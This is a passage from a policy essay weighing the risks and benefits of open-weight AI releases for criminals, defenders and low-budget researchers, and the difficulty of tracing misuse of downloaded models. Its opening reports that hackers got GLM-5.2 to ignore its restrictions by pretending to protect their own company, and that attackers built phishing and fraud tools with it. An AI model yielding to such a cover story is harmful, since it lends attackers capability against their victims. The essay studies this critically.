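Open releases should matter most to people without money, skill or accounts, who in Commey's model almost never find a substitute. There is evidence that such people are interested. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to ignore its restrictions. Sometimes they only had to claim they were protecting their own company. Roye Bass of the security firm Halcyon said attackers could now build their own phishing and fraud tools from GLM-5.2 instead of buying them from other criminals.

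Much of this describes what hackers could do, and all of it comes from companies that sell protection against them. The discussion of prompts also suggests that many of these hackers were using the model as published, or a hosted copy, since someone who had retrained the weights to remove refusals wouldn't need a cover story. Baker added that many of the AI-generated exploits and malicious programs seen so far were not very good, and that hackers did not yet have the skill to use AI for attacks on the much larger scale they wanted. Lawfare likewise judges that open models speed up expert users' work but cannot run fully automated campaigns.

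The trade in stolen keys suggests that Commey's near-zero rate is too low for some of these people. If they can already buy access to a closed model, a release makes access cheaper and harder to cut off, but it brings forward less capability than Commey's model implies.

### Defenders

Hugging Face's switch from commercial models to GLM-5.2 after the July 2026 intrusion is the clearest case in which closed models failed a legitimate user. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept sensitive evidence away from outside companies. It later recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted, self-hosted model ready for work they reject. As Commey notes, nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse such requests or how long a defender needs to get an exception.

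The case is stronger evidence for the value of open weights in general than for the value of GLM-5.2's release in particular. DeepSeek V4 Pro had been available since April, and Hugging Face could have tried it instead. V4 Pro was weaker than GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks, but sorting through recorded events is probably easier than carrying out an attack. If V4 Pro would have been good enough, the release of GLM-5.2 saved Hugging Face no time.

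Other defenders use open models by choice. The security firm Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend for "frontier-like" cybersecurity work, and Lawfare reports that researchers are getting better at finding software flaws with open models that trail the frontier. According to Commey, a US memorandum of June 2026 lets national-security agencies adapt open-source systems where ordinary commercial access is unsuitable, and requires them to prevent vendors from disabling systems the agencies depend on.

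Slow software updates can cancel the benefit defenders get from having the same open models as attackers. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that an open model could turn published security fixes into attacks before users received the fixes.

### Researchers with small budgets

Researchers often need the weights because they cannot inspect the internal workings of a hosted model and can rarely retrain it freely. AISI, which is well funded, says some of its own safety research depends on access to weights. The evidence for poorer institutions is mostly indirect. The study of personal computers used 22 model files on two Apple machines and a PC with a gaming card, equipment that many university departments could afford. TinyZero and the other low-cost reasoning projects of early 2025 also started from small open models.

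This work rarely depends on the newest or largest release. A department that can't afford 19 chips gains little directly from Kimi K3, and a study of how models respond to compression can use last year's models. Open publication as a whole matters a great deal to these researchers, but withholding any one frontier-class model would usually delay them less than it would delay a well-equipped laboratory that wants to study that model.

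### Why misuse of downloaded models is hard to see

Threat reports from 2025 and 2026 describe many operations that relied on hosted, closed models. OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks by October 2025, and many of them combined ChatGPT with other models such as Claude or DeepSeek (Scripps News). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that one operation may use different models at different stages. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants and used ChatGPT to write posts, automate logins, and polish work reports that revealed their security precautions. These operators wanted to stay hidden but evidently found a hosted model convenient enough to take the risk.

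But these reports can't show how much misuse runs on downloaded weights. OpenAI can see what happens on its own service, so it learned of the plan to use DeepSeek only because the planners discussed it with ChatGPT. Google has more sources. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers becoming more productive at research, deception and writing malware. The May edition, which reports AI use on an "industrial scale", draws on Gemini, the group's own research and Mandiant, Google's security company, which investigates break-ins. But even when investigators find a program or message that looks machine-written, they may not be able to tell which model wrote it.

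Even widespread misuse of private copies would leave little trace in investigators' reports. Suppose 50 harmful operations use hosted models and 50 use private copies, and investigators identify the model in 20% of the hosted cases and 1% of the private ones. They would then report 10 hosted cases and, on average, 0.5 private ones, so about 95% of reported cases would involve hosted models.

The people who publish the evidence also have a stake in what it shows. Companies that sell closed models benefit from showing that their monitoring works, and security firms benefit from warnings about models that nobody monitors. Governments have so far contributed more evidence on what open models can do, which AISI and CAISI test, than on who is using them.

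Evidence from the computers attackers use avoids part of this bias. OALABS obtained the hacker's working files from a compromised machine he was using to launch attacks. Those files could have contained traces of a downloaded model just as easily as traces of a closed one, and they suggested that he used closed models. One case can't establish how common either kind is, but a few dozen such finds would be better evidence about the use of open weights than a longer list of banned accounts.
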